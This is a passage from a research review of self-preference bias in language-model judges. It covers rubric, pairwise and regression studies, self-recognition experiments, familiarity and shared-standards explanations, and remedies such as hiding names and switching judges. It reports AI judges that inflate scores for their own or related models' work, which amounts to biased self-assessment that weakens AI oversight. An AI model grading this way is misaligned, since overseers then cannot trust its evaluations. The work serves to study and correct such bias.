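The ratios were much lower on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but none exceeded 1.5, and Pombal and colleagues count only two as statistically significant. Gemma 3 27B had a ratio of 1.08 and Qwen 3 235B had 1.30. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, 1.47. That figure is based on 7 false passes among 32 failed criteria and has an interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

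These low ratios aren't good evidence of fairness, because some judges had little room to show a preference. As a judge, Gemma 3 4B passed unrelated models on 96% of the criteria they failed. Even if it had passed itself on every criterion it failed, its ratio would have been only 1.04.

Nine of the judges, all open-weight models, also graded the IFEval answers by pairwise comparison and by direct scoring. Their self-preference was about the same with direct scoring as with rubrics, but much stronger with pairwise comparison. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can more easily identify and favour its own answer when that answer appears next to another model's.

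Another, more mechanical reason may be that a slight lean is enough to decide a pairwise comparison between two close answers, while in rubric grading it has no effect unless it turns a "no" into a "yes" on a specific criterion. Even then the effect is often limited, since most IFEval prompts have only one or two criteria. When a rubric judge overrated its own answer against a better one, the result was a tie in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge, and an outright win in the rest. The comparison of formats left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money, so it is unknown whether rubrics reduce bias as much in the judges that researchers use most.

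### Points on a medical test

Pombal and colleagues measured how much the bias changes a score out of 100 on HealthBench, the medical chat test with more subjective criteria. They had no program to check these criteria, so they used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each family, as the reference label. For each judge and writer model, they subtracted the reference score from the judge's score. They then subtracted the judge's average excess across all writer models to remove leniency.

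GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many by this measure. Its false-pass rate was 8.3% on its own answers and 5.4% on unrelated models' answers, a ratio of 1.54. The ratio fell to 1.38 when the comparison included only models of similar quality. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma, gave itself 10.9 points too many. Claude Haiku overrated itself by 1.0 point and Claude Sonnet by 1.5, but Sonnet overrated GPT-5 by more, 1.9 points. Because Sonnet also overrated GPT-5, a point or two of GPT-5's excess may reflect something in its answers that the five reference judges undervalued.

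The Llama judges showed no self-preference. They passed their own failures less often than they passed failures from unrelated models, with ratios of 0.80 for Scout and 0.71 for Maverick. Scout appears to overrate its own answers by 2.6 points, but the ten judges from other families overrated them by 2.5 points on average, a difference of about 0.1 points.

A judge looks fairer than it is when the reference includes its own vote. GPT-oss-120B, one of the five reference judges, had a ratio of 1.00, which rose to 1.30 when its vote was removed from the reference. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 when the reference excluded all GPT models. The other judges' ratios barely changed.

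### Places in a ranking

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested newer models by having eight models rank each other's answers, and their own, to physicians' questions. Self-preference averaged 1.22 places but varied ninefold between judges. The table shows where the seven other judges placed each model's answers on average, and where the model placed them itself. The figures in the third column are calculated from the share of rival answers that each judge ranked below its own.

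| Judge | Place given by the other judges | Place given by the model itself | Self-preference (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

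GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges placed them in the middle of the field. Claude Opus 5 raised its own answers by only 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked them second on average, so it could have raised them by one place at most. The 0.97 figure may therefore understate how strongly it favors its own answers. The gap in places is a poor measure of bias for models near the top, though it is fair for those in the middle of the field.

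The same judges also scored the answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and these raw scores give a different result. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers an average of 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked its own answer above 94% of rival answers. Terra's raw scores make it look biased against itself because it grades harshly overall.

The size of the effect varied much less across kinds of question than across judges. It ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. When judges ranked answers only on overall quality, without the five criteria, the effect was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. In 200 simulated consultations, where each model played the doctor and another model played the patient, the average fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on the length of the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference dropped most, to an average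 of 0.89.

No physicians have yet ranked these answers for comparison, so GPT-5.6 Sol could be right about its own answers and the other seven judges wrong. All eight judges are unlikely to be right about their own answers, since those answers cannot all deserve a higher place. But one or two judges could be, and the study cannot identify which.

### A regression on human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, do have human verdicts. They collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, 5,364 answers in all. Three trained raters scored each answer on six dimensions, such as helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness to a source text. The nine models then scored the answers on the same dimensions. The regression explains the score that judge j gives to an answer as a sum:

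Score = α + δ_j + β_j · S + γ_j · own + λ_F · relative + η_d + error

S is the average human score, and β_j measures how closely the judge's scores follow it. The judge's leniency is δ_j, and η_d adjusts for the dimension. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "relative" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it; otherwise each is 0. So among answers that the human raters scored equally, γ_j is the judge's self-preference and λ_F is its family preference.

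The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-preference. Two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings would predict. Family preference was positive for the Claude and GPT families and absent for Llama and Mistral. The coefficients were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But nearly all the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and 0.02 was about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, enough to reverse their order.

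Some of this apparent bias may reflect real differences in quality that the human scores missed. All three raters agreed on 81% of the scores, but most scores were near the top, and agreement beyond chance was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect). Because the human scores are noisy, the regression can't fully adjust for the better answers of strong models, and because it has no separate term for the writer, some of the remaining difference in quality ends up in γ_j. Strong models would then seem to favour themselves and weak ones to do the opposite, which is roughly the pattern in the results. This can't fully explain the results, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had a positive coefficient despite being among the weaker models. The results also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of models from other families. They collected the judgments in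 November 2024, so the figures describe models that are now old.

### Grading conduct

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether a model behaves well than tests of whether an answer is complete or a program works. Its 500 prompts concern risks to children. In some, a user wants help deceiving or manipulating a child. In others, a young user is becoming dependent on the model or describes a crisis. A good response refuses, calms the situation or directs the child to human help. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, score the risk in each response from 1 to 5. The benchmark combines their scores and counts a response as unacceptable if the combined score is 1.7 or higher.

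These three judges are also among the models under test. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues first compared the failure rates that each judge alone would produce, and saw no strong sign that judges went easy on themselves. They then fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 decisions by single judges:

log-odds(unacceptable) = α + β · same family + (a term for the responding model) + (a term for the judge)

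The regression includes terms for the responding model and the judge, which control for how well the model behaves and how lenient the judge is. Of the five responding models, the only one related to each judge is the judge itself, so in practice β measures self-preference. β was −0.350, which multiplies the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by about 0.70.

A model that would fail 30% of the prompts under an unrelated judge would fail about 23% when judging itself. A failure rate of 58%, the worst in the benchmark, would drop to about 49%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 7% would drop to about 5%. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues call the effect modest, and for their purpose it is, because the terms for the responding models are up to five times as large, so the order of the models stays the same. But a study of disposition transfer may need to detect a gain of a few points in a single model, and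 a seven-point drop in the failure rate would obscure that gain.

The reported significance (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹) probably overstates the certainty. Three judges graded each response and five models answered each prompt, so the 7,489 decisions are not independent, and the regression has no term for the prompt. It also uses one β for all three judges, which would hide a large bias in one judge and none in another. Still, the regression revealed an effect that was not apparent from comparing the failure rates by eye, so researchers who rely on such a comparison could miss one.

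### A null result and its limits

*Pressure Reveals Character* reports almost no bias. Its benchmark tests 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of correction. Claude Opus 4.5 was the main judge, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also graded about 450 of the transcripts as a check for bias.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, GPT-5.2 scored them 0.39 points higher, and Gemini 3 Pro scored them 0.35 points higher, so the outside judges agreed that the Claude models behaved better. After an adjustment for how widely each judge spread its scores, the Claude judge favoured Claude models by 0.01 points more than the outside judges did. By comparison, the average scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini differed by 0.72 points solely because one was more lenient.

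The design is sound because it compares different judges on the same transcripts. But the paper gives no margin of error for its estimate of 0.01, so the estimate means little on its own. The published figures allow a rough calculation of the margin. The Claude judge's scores had a standard deviation of 1.39 and correlated at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's and 0.72 with Gemini's. If the two outside judges agreed with each other about as well, and Claude models produced 3 in every 24 transcripts, matching their share of the models, the 95% margin is about ±0.25 points. If Claude models had produced half the transcripts, it would be about ±0.16.

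So the check could have detected a large bias. Bodhwani and colleagues' figure for a Claude judge of customer-service agents, 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, would correspond to half a point here, well outside the margin. GPT-5's bias of 4.6 points out of 100 on HealthBench would correspond to about 0.18 points, which a check of this size would miss more often than it would find. The result rules out gross favouritism by one Claude judge, but not a bias of several percent of the scale. The paper did not test whether GPT or Gemini judges favour their own families.

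### How biases cancel in an average

An average bias near zero can also come from real biases that cancel out. Suppose a judge scores its own family 0.3 points too high on ten behaviours that depend on a warm and careful tone, and 0.3 points too low on ten others because it is especially strict about them. Its average bias is zero, but a researcher who trains a model to admit mistakes and measures only that behaviour would get scores that are 0.3 points too high or too low.

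Opposing biases cancel out in several of the studies. When Pombal and colleagues fitted one regression to all twelve judges' false passes on HealthBench, the overall effect of grading one's own answer was indistinguishable from zero, because judges like GPT-5 offset judges like the two Llamas. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that a single judge's bias can vary between dimensions. Llama 3 8B's negative coefficient came largely from faithfulness, where it marked its own answers down although human raters saw little difference between models. For the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-preference was strongest on logical correctness.

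The Bloom results give at least a hint of the same thing for conduct, since the Claude judge gave itself one of the worst scores on self-preservation. The bias check in *Pressure Reveals Character* could not show such differences because its 450 transcripts covered 37 behaviours, or about twelve transcripts each. If the models were evenly represented, only one or two of those twelve would be from a Claude model.

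### The most exposed judges, formats and traits

GPT judges show the largest self-preference in most of these comparisons, with GPT-5 leading on code and GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in the medical rankings. On HealthBench, only the tiny Gemma 3 4B gave itself more extra points than GPT-5 did. The pattern has lasted several generations, as GPT-4o already had a positive coefficient in the 2024 data. It matters in practice because OpenAI's models are also the most common judges in medical evaluations, according to a review cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Claude judges usually show a smaller bias, and Llama judges little or none. These orderings depend on the method, though. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of equal quality, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own less often than its baseline.

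A more accurate judge doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code and had the highest ratio. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 at its default setting. At low, medium and high reasoning effort its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and its ratio rose to between 1.55 and 1.63. Part of that increase may be arithmetic, since the ratio rises whenever errors on other models' answers fall faster than errors on the judge's own. GPT-5's ratio was between 1.47 and 1.71 at every setting, with intervals too wide to show a trend.

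The evidence suggests that the bias is worst in pairwise comparison. Rubrics reduce it most when each criterion is concrete, and Pombal and colleagues' regression on HealthBench indicates which criteria are not concrete. The regression estimates how much each property of a criterion multiplies the odds of a false pass when a judge grades its own answer, beyond the property's effect on other models' answers. The factor was 6.5 for criteria about communication, though the interval ran from 1.1 to 38. It was 2.2 for emergency referrals, 2.1 for global health and 1.5 for complex responses. Criteria that describe a fault had a factor of only 1.08, and criteria about following instructions showed no extra self-preference.

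Self-preference may be stronger for longer outputs, but the results are mixed. On LiveCodeBench, the average ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.3 for the longest quarter. In the medical rankings, self-preference was weaker for answers longer than a model's usual ones but stronger for consultations that were longer than usual.

Tests of dispositions often require the kind of verdict that gave judges the most room to favour their own family on HealthBench. Judging whether a model expressed concern in the right way, or sent a distressed user to human help soon enough, is more like applying HealthBench's communication and emergency criteria than checking that a reply contains no commas. Judges have less to interpret when they answer a yes/no question about an observable act, such as whether the model disclosed the error or sent the email. The design most exposed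 to self-preference would have a GPT judge decide which of two replies, one of them from a GPT model, handled a delicate conversation better.

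## Do judges recognise their own text, and is that why they prefer it?

In most of the experiments so far, nobody told the judge which answers were its own. A judge that favours them anyway must be reacting to something in the text. There are four main explanations:

- Recognition: the judge can tell that a text is its own, and scores it higher for that reason.
- Familiarity: the judge scores text higher when it finds the words easy to predict, and its own text is usually the easiest.
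- Shared style: the judge rewards surface features, such as certain words or bulleted lists, that it also tends to produce.
- Shared standards or errors: the judge applies the same idea of a good answer when it writes and when it grades, including the same mistakes.

These explanations overlap. A model that often opens with a caveat has a recognisable style, can easily predict such openings, and may also rate the caveat as good practice. The explanations still call for different remedies. Rewording an answer may disguise which model wrote it, but it won't help when the judge shares the writer's mistakes.

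### The founding experiment on recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which already contained human summaries. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a human or another model, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which was better. They asked each question twice, with the order of the summaries swapped, and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to its own summary.

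When shown two summaries, GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its own from those of the GPT models. The models did worse when shown one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 could then distinguish authors to any useful degree, and it labelled nearly every summary, including its own, as written by someone else.

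The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, to pick out their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were more than 90% accurate. Their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their recognition scores. Training on one collection of articles had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

To check whether any extra training would strengthen the preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained more copies on tasks unrelated to authorship. Some learned to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. Others learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between recognition score and preference for their own summaries as the copies trained on authorship.

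Models trained to recognise their own summaries don't sit above the line formed by the other models, so they show no more self-preference than their recognition scores predict. This is evidence against one alternative explanation, that the training may have taught them that their own summary is the right answer to any question. If it had, their self-preference would be higher than their recognition scores predict.

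But the common line does not show that recognition causes preference. Training a model to count vowels cannot teach it much about its own prose, so if that training changes the recognition score, it must do so through something more general, which could also change the preference score directly. Suppose a model learns to choose the longer summary in every pair, whatever the question. If its own summary is longer in 70% of pairs, it will score 70% on both recognition and preference, which puts it exactly on the line even though it has not recognised its own text.

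Confidence could have a similar effect, because both scores are averages of the model's probabilities. Training that makes a model answer more decisively can move both away from 50%. One GPT-3.5 result fits this explanation. Across pairs of XSUM summaries, the rank correlation between the model's confidence that it had written a summary and its preference for that summary rose from 0.41 to 0.69 after training on only two examples, which is very little to learn about authorship from. But Llama 2's correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

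Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial and do not claim to have proved the causal link. They also point out that a model may recognise its text by a feature such as length, in which case length would be part of the mechanism rather than an alternative explanation. The experiment had no human judgements of which summaries were better, and the two GPT models' preference reversed when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with a control for bad judging.

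### Can current models recognise their own text?

Later results conflict, mostly because researchers ask the question in different ways. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 short texts of about 100 words and 100 long ones of about 500. Each model also read every text and said whether it had written it. On average, the models were right 82.1% of the time on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, since each model had written only a tenth of the texts.

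In a second task, the models chose each text's author from a list of all ten models. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked high quality with these well-known names.

These poor results partly reflect what a model will say about itself. GPT-5 once rejected its own name on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released. In another case it answered "no", giving the reason that it would be wrong to claim authorship without being certain. A model could detect a difference between its own text and other text and still fail both tasks. The pairwise format that Panickssery and colleagues used avoids some of this because the model must choose one of two texts.

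Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, got much better results from Llama 3.1 70B with a yes/no question. The probability that the model claimed a one-sentence news summary as its own was about 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries it had written and near zero for human ones, on about 30 summaries of each kind. But the probability was about as high for summaries by the base version of Llama, which had not gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

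The same model also wrote summaries in character, as a librarian and as a pirate. When it later read them without a persona, it identified the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of only 0.05. So the model seems to recognise text that sounds like its usual assistant voice, whoever wrote it. This kind of recognition could extend to text from other models in the judge's family, and perhaps to text from student models that have learned to write like them.

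A judge may also react to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next word. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Across a wider range of models, the effect was close to zero at 2 billion parameters and largest at 70 billion. Base models barely showed it.

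G. and Lindsey then tested explicit reports. They sometimes wrote the first words of Llama's answer themselves, then asked it whether someone had done so, and it could often tell. They could reverse its verdict by replacing part of its internal representation of the question. The component of this change that tracked surprise had no effect on the verdict, and the rest of the change accounted for the whole reversal. The explicit report therefore relied on a different mechanism from the drop in entropy.

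If judging works in a similar way, a model could fail Bai and colleagues' tests and still favour its own text. This is a conjecture, since G. and Lindsey did not have their models grade anything. Also, when a model detects an opening it did not write in its own reply, it is doing a different task from recognising text it wrote in another conversation.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reviews several of the conflicting results and cites evidence that self-recognition varies with the question format, the structure of the conversation and the subject. The newest models may be better at recognising their own text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, reports that frontier models can identify a text's author from that text alone. The near-chance results of 2025 therefore don't justify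 assuming that a current judge cannot recognise its own family's text.

### Does a judge favour the text that it claims?

Even a model that recognises its own text perfectly might not use that ability when grading. Pombal and colleagues looked for a link between recognition and self-preference by asking nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. They then split each judge's own outputs by its answer and calculated the self-preference ratio for each group, where 1 again means no self-preference.

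| Test | Ratio when the judge claimed its own output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval (simple instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical chat) | 1.01 | 0.78 |

When judges assessed programs, self-preference appeared only where the judge said it had written the program. This seems to be good evidence that recognition causes the preference, but judges may instead claim the programs they already prefer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to pick out their own answer chose the one they considered best. A judge that does this will both claim a program and predict that it passes its tests because the program looks correct to it.

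A comparison using other models' programs could separate these readings. If a judge is lenient because it identifies a program as its own, it should also be more lenient with rivals' programs that it misidentifies as its own than with those that look equally good to it but that it does not identify as its own. The split above covers only the judge's own outputs, so it does not test this.

### A label that names the author

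Telling the judge who the author is makes it easier to study the effect of believed authorship. Chae and colleagues did this in a second experiment, after their ten judges showed no overall self-preference on unlabelled sets of story elements. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of sets that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each pair had one set chosen by the judge and one chosen by another model. The judge then graded every set twice, once labelled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so each label was true for half of the sets.

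Sets labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 out of 7, while the same sets scored about 4.5 when labelled as another model's. The estimated effect of the label was 0.43 points, and it was nearly the same whichever model had actually chosen the set. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with its scores for unlabelled sets, Claude Opus 4.7 scored sets labelled as its own 0.28 points higher and sets labelled as another model's about the same. GPT-5.5 scored sets labelled as another model's 0.34 points lower and sets labelled as its own about the same. Six judges both raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's.

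The real author made almost no difference, but the design guaranteed a result close to that. Chae and colleagues had matched the sets on the judge's own earlier scores, so any preference for its own choices was already built into the matching. The experiment therefore shows that a label can bias a judge, but not that judges are unbiased without one.

The effect also appeared with full-length text. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a uniform style. Telling a judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

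Labelling texts with real model names introduces another bias, towards models with a good reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, across three commercial judges. A Claude judge would then appear to favour itself and a Gemini judge to mark itself down, although both would be responding to the same reputations. Panickssery and colleagues had also tried swapping the labels on their summaries. On XSUM, the two GPT judges switched their preference to whichever summary was labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2.

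Removing the author label eliminates any bias caused by the label, and a false label can redirect that bias, but neither change affects bias caused by the text itself. Most of the figures in the previous section come from judges that received no author labels, so the label effect cannot explain them. The label effect matters more in systems that show a model its earlier answer, tell the model that it wrote it, and ask for an evaluation or improvement.

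### Text that the judge finds predictable

A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, given the tokens before it. Judge-side likelihood is the probability of an answer under the judge's own predictions. For an answer of N tokens, the usual summary is the average log-probability per token:

L = (1/N) · Σ log p(token given the preceding tokens)

Perplexity is e^(−L), so text with high likelihood has low perplexity. A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity under that model.

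Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour such text whoever wrote it. They worked with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They first measured bias as the difference between two rates:

Bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when humans prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer, when humans prefer that one)

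GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight judges. It agreed with humans in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer and in 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the rival's, a difference of 52 percentage points. Some of this gap may come from cases that were hard to judge.

To test for familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair. They grouped pairs with similar differences and compared how often the judge and the humans chose the first answer. Four of the six open models tested this way, along with several newer Llama models, followed perplexity more closely than humans did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers.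 This suggests that authorship had no additional effect on those four judges' choices.

The main gap in this argument is that the perplexity test excluded GPT-4, the most biased judge, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. One of the smaller judges, the OpenAssistant project's 12-billion-parameter model, also fits the theory badly. It favoured low-perplexity text more than humans did and assigned lower perplexity to its own text than to other text, so it should have favoured itself, but its measured bias was slightly negative. It may just have been a poor judge, since it was an early, weak model.

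### What the 61% figure means

Awuni and colleagues tested the same idea on family preference. Their judges assigned much higher probability to text from their own family, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for text from other families. These correspond to token probabilities of about one half and one quarter, or perplexities of about 2 and 4.

They then added likelihood to a regression that predicted the judge's support for an answer. They measured likelihood as the answer's log-probability minus its opponent's. With this addition, the coefficient for belonging to the judge's family fell by 61%, from 0.299 (35% higher odds of support) to 0.116 (12% higher odds). Likelihood was itself a strong predictor of support.

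Awuni and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Nobody varied the likelihood of the text while keeping everything else the same, so likelihood may be a proxy for something else. For example, two related models might both learn in training to acknowledge uncertainty before giving advice. When one judges the other, it assigns the acknowledgement a high probability and a high rating, both because of that training. Adding likelihood to the regression would then shrink the family coefficient even if likelihood had no effect on the verdict. Familiar text may also be better in ways that the judge correctly values.

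Subtracting the coefficient after a new variable is added from the coefficient before also does not give a share of the effect. In a logistic regression, the size of each coefficient depends on how much of the variation in the outcome the other variables explain, so a coefficient can change when a variable is added, even if the two are unrelated. This is unlikely to have produced the fall, because adding an unrelated variable usually makes the other coefficients larger.

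The remaining 39% is no better as an estimate of what familiarity doesn't explain. Awuni and colleagues calculated likelihood from only the first 400 characters of each answer. If that only roughly measures how familiar the whole answer is, the regression leaves some of the effect of familiarity in the family coefficient.

### Evidence against familiarity

Pombal and colleagues found less support for familiarity in rubric grading. They sorted outputs into four groups by how predictable each was to the judge, to compare the judge's own outputs with similarly predictable ones from other models. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio in each group should be close to 1. In the most predictable group it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Only the result for programs differs substantially from 1, and its interval is wide, from 1.10 to 2.61.

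The groups are also broad, so a judge's own programs may still have been the most predictable ones within the most predictable quarter. In that case, familiarity could still explain some of the preference. The other three groups add little evidence because the judges' own outputs rarely fell into them. The result gives reason to doubt that familiarity explains all of the preference, but it does not rule out a large contribution.

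Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as the explanation. Each of their models tended to choose certain story elements, and a simple classifier could identify which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A judge's own sets should therefore have been the most familiar to it, yet it did not favour them. But they did not measure how predictable each set was to each judge, and the experiment tests familiarity with a choice of story elements rather than with wording.

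Results on famous texts suggest more clearly that a text can be familiar to a model without the model recognising it as its own. Llama 3.1 70B assigned very low perplexity to well-known passages such as the Declaration of Independence, but G. reports that it almost never labelled them as its own writing. Low perplexity alone does not make a model claim a text, though it could still raise the score the model gives as a judge.

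### Disguising the style

If a judge's preference for its own text depends on wording, small changes to the wording should weaken that preference. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), tested cases where the judge's own answer was objectively worse than its rival's. Replacing two words with synonyms significantly reduced the judges' ability to recognise their own answers, most of all in the stronger models. The judges also chose their own worse answers less often, which made them more accurate.

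Two synonyms barely change what an answer says, so the judges must have been responding partly to its wording. This is some of the best evidence that the bias is not only a matter of shared standards. But it does not show which property of the wording matters, because recognition, familiarity and shared style all predict the result. An unexpected synonym makes an answer harder to recognise and less predictable, and may make it read slightly worse.

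Broad similarity in style did not explain the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. They used a separate language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its general meaning and manner, then compared the lists. An answer's similarity to the judge's own writing did not predict the judge's support for it (p = 0.91). This measure can miss specific habits such as bulleted lists or hedging, so the result does not rule out a preference for such features.

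### Shared standards and shared mistakes

A judge may favour models in its own family because they share its standards for a good answer. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the objects around the user and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. Human raters and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The training that led GPT-4 to include the explanation may also have led it to favour the explanation when judging. If so, it would favour any model that had learned to answer the same way.

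*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) finds that judges also give higher scores to models whose mistakes overlap more with their own. One of the judges, Gemma 2 27B, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models, ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will miss that mistake, even if it doesn't recognise the text or prefer its style. If overlap in mistakes drives the bias, a shared developer is only a rough guide to which models a judge will favour.

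When Roytburg and colleagues compared responses that gave the same wrong answer, two large judges still favoured their own text, so shared mistakes cannot explain all of the preference either. In those cases, the preference must have come from how the answers were written or argued.

### What survives, and which remedies follow

Recognition is not necessary for family preference. The judges that Awuni and colleagues studied favoured answers from related models without seeing their own. A judge might mistake a related model's text for its own, as Llama did with text from its base version, but no experiment has yet shown that this mistake raises the score the judge gives. Recognition may still add to self-preference, especially in pairwise comparison.

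Familiarity has the strongest statistical support, though mostly in older open models, and nobody has varied it while holding other factors fixed. Shared standards and mistakes are the most natural explanation for cases like GPT-4's caveat, and they probably contribute to GPT-5's leniency towards faulty code. A general preference for similar style has the weakest support, although the synonym experiment suggests that specific features of wording do matter. More than one of these explanations probably applies to most judges.

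| Source of the bias | Hiding names | Paraphrasing | Using an unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label naming the author | Removes it | No effect while the label remains | Removes favour for "own" work, but not for famous names |
| Recognition of the text | No effect | Reduces it | Removes it, unless the new judge mistakes the text for its own |
| Familiarity | No effect | Reduces it if the new wording is less predictable to the judge | Reduces it if the text is less predictable to the new judge |
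| Shared style | No effect | Reduces it if the favoured features disappear | Reduces it if the new judge likes other features |
| Shared standards or errors | No effect | Little effect, because the content stays the same | Reduces it only where the new judge's standards and errors differ |

Hiding model names takes almost no effort and removes a bias that can reach several tenths of a point. Researchers should also remove phrases such as "your previous answer" from the judge's instructions and check for answers in which a model names itself. But judges can still favour their own text when it is unlabelled, and hiding identity removed little of the bias in the medical rankings.

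Paraphrasing can address biases that depend on wording, but the choice of paraphraser matters. If a Claude model rewrites every answer, the answers may all become more familiar to a Claude judge. That makes the comparison between writers fairer, but it may also shift the judge's scores overall. Paraphrasing is also a problem in tests of dispositions, because the wording is often part of the behaviour. For example, the judge should assess whether a model admits a mistake plainly or buries the admission in excuses, and a paraphrase can turn one into the other.

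Of these remedies, only changing the judge can address shared standards, so it is the most important one for studies of conduct. A Claude judge and a Claude student may have learned the same view of what honesty or care requires, and rewording will not remove that agreement. Using a judge from a different developer does not guarantee independence. The new judge should also make different mistakes and assign the student's text a lower probability than the original judge does, and researchers can measure both if they have access to the judge's probabilities.

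## Do judges favour models trained on text from their own family?

A model trained on text from a judge's family can pick up the judge's wording, habits and standards, even if the model itself belongs to another family. The judge may then favour that model, a problem called preference leakage.

Li, Sun and colleagues named this effect and ran the main experiment on it in *Preference Leakage* (2025). Li and colleagues presented an expanded version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In the experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, producing six student models. They avoided the chat versions of Mistral and Qwen because those may already have learned from another model's text.

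The three generators then judged pairs of students that shared a base model. The questions came from two standard tests, Arena-Hard (500 questions, ties allowed) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions, no ties). Because all the judges assess the same two students, comparing their verdicts works like the column contrast.

### A relative score

Call the two generators i and j, and name each student after its generator. W(i,i) is the share of comparisons that student i wins when model i judges, and W(j,i) is its share when model j judges. M(i) is the average of those two shares. The preference leakage score is:

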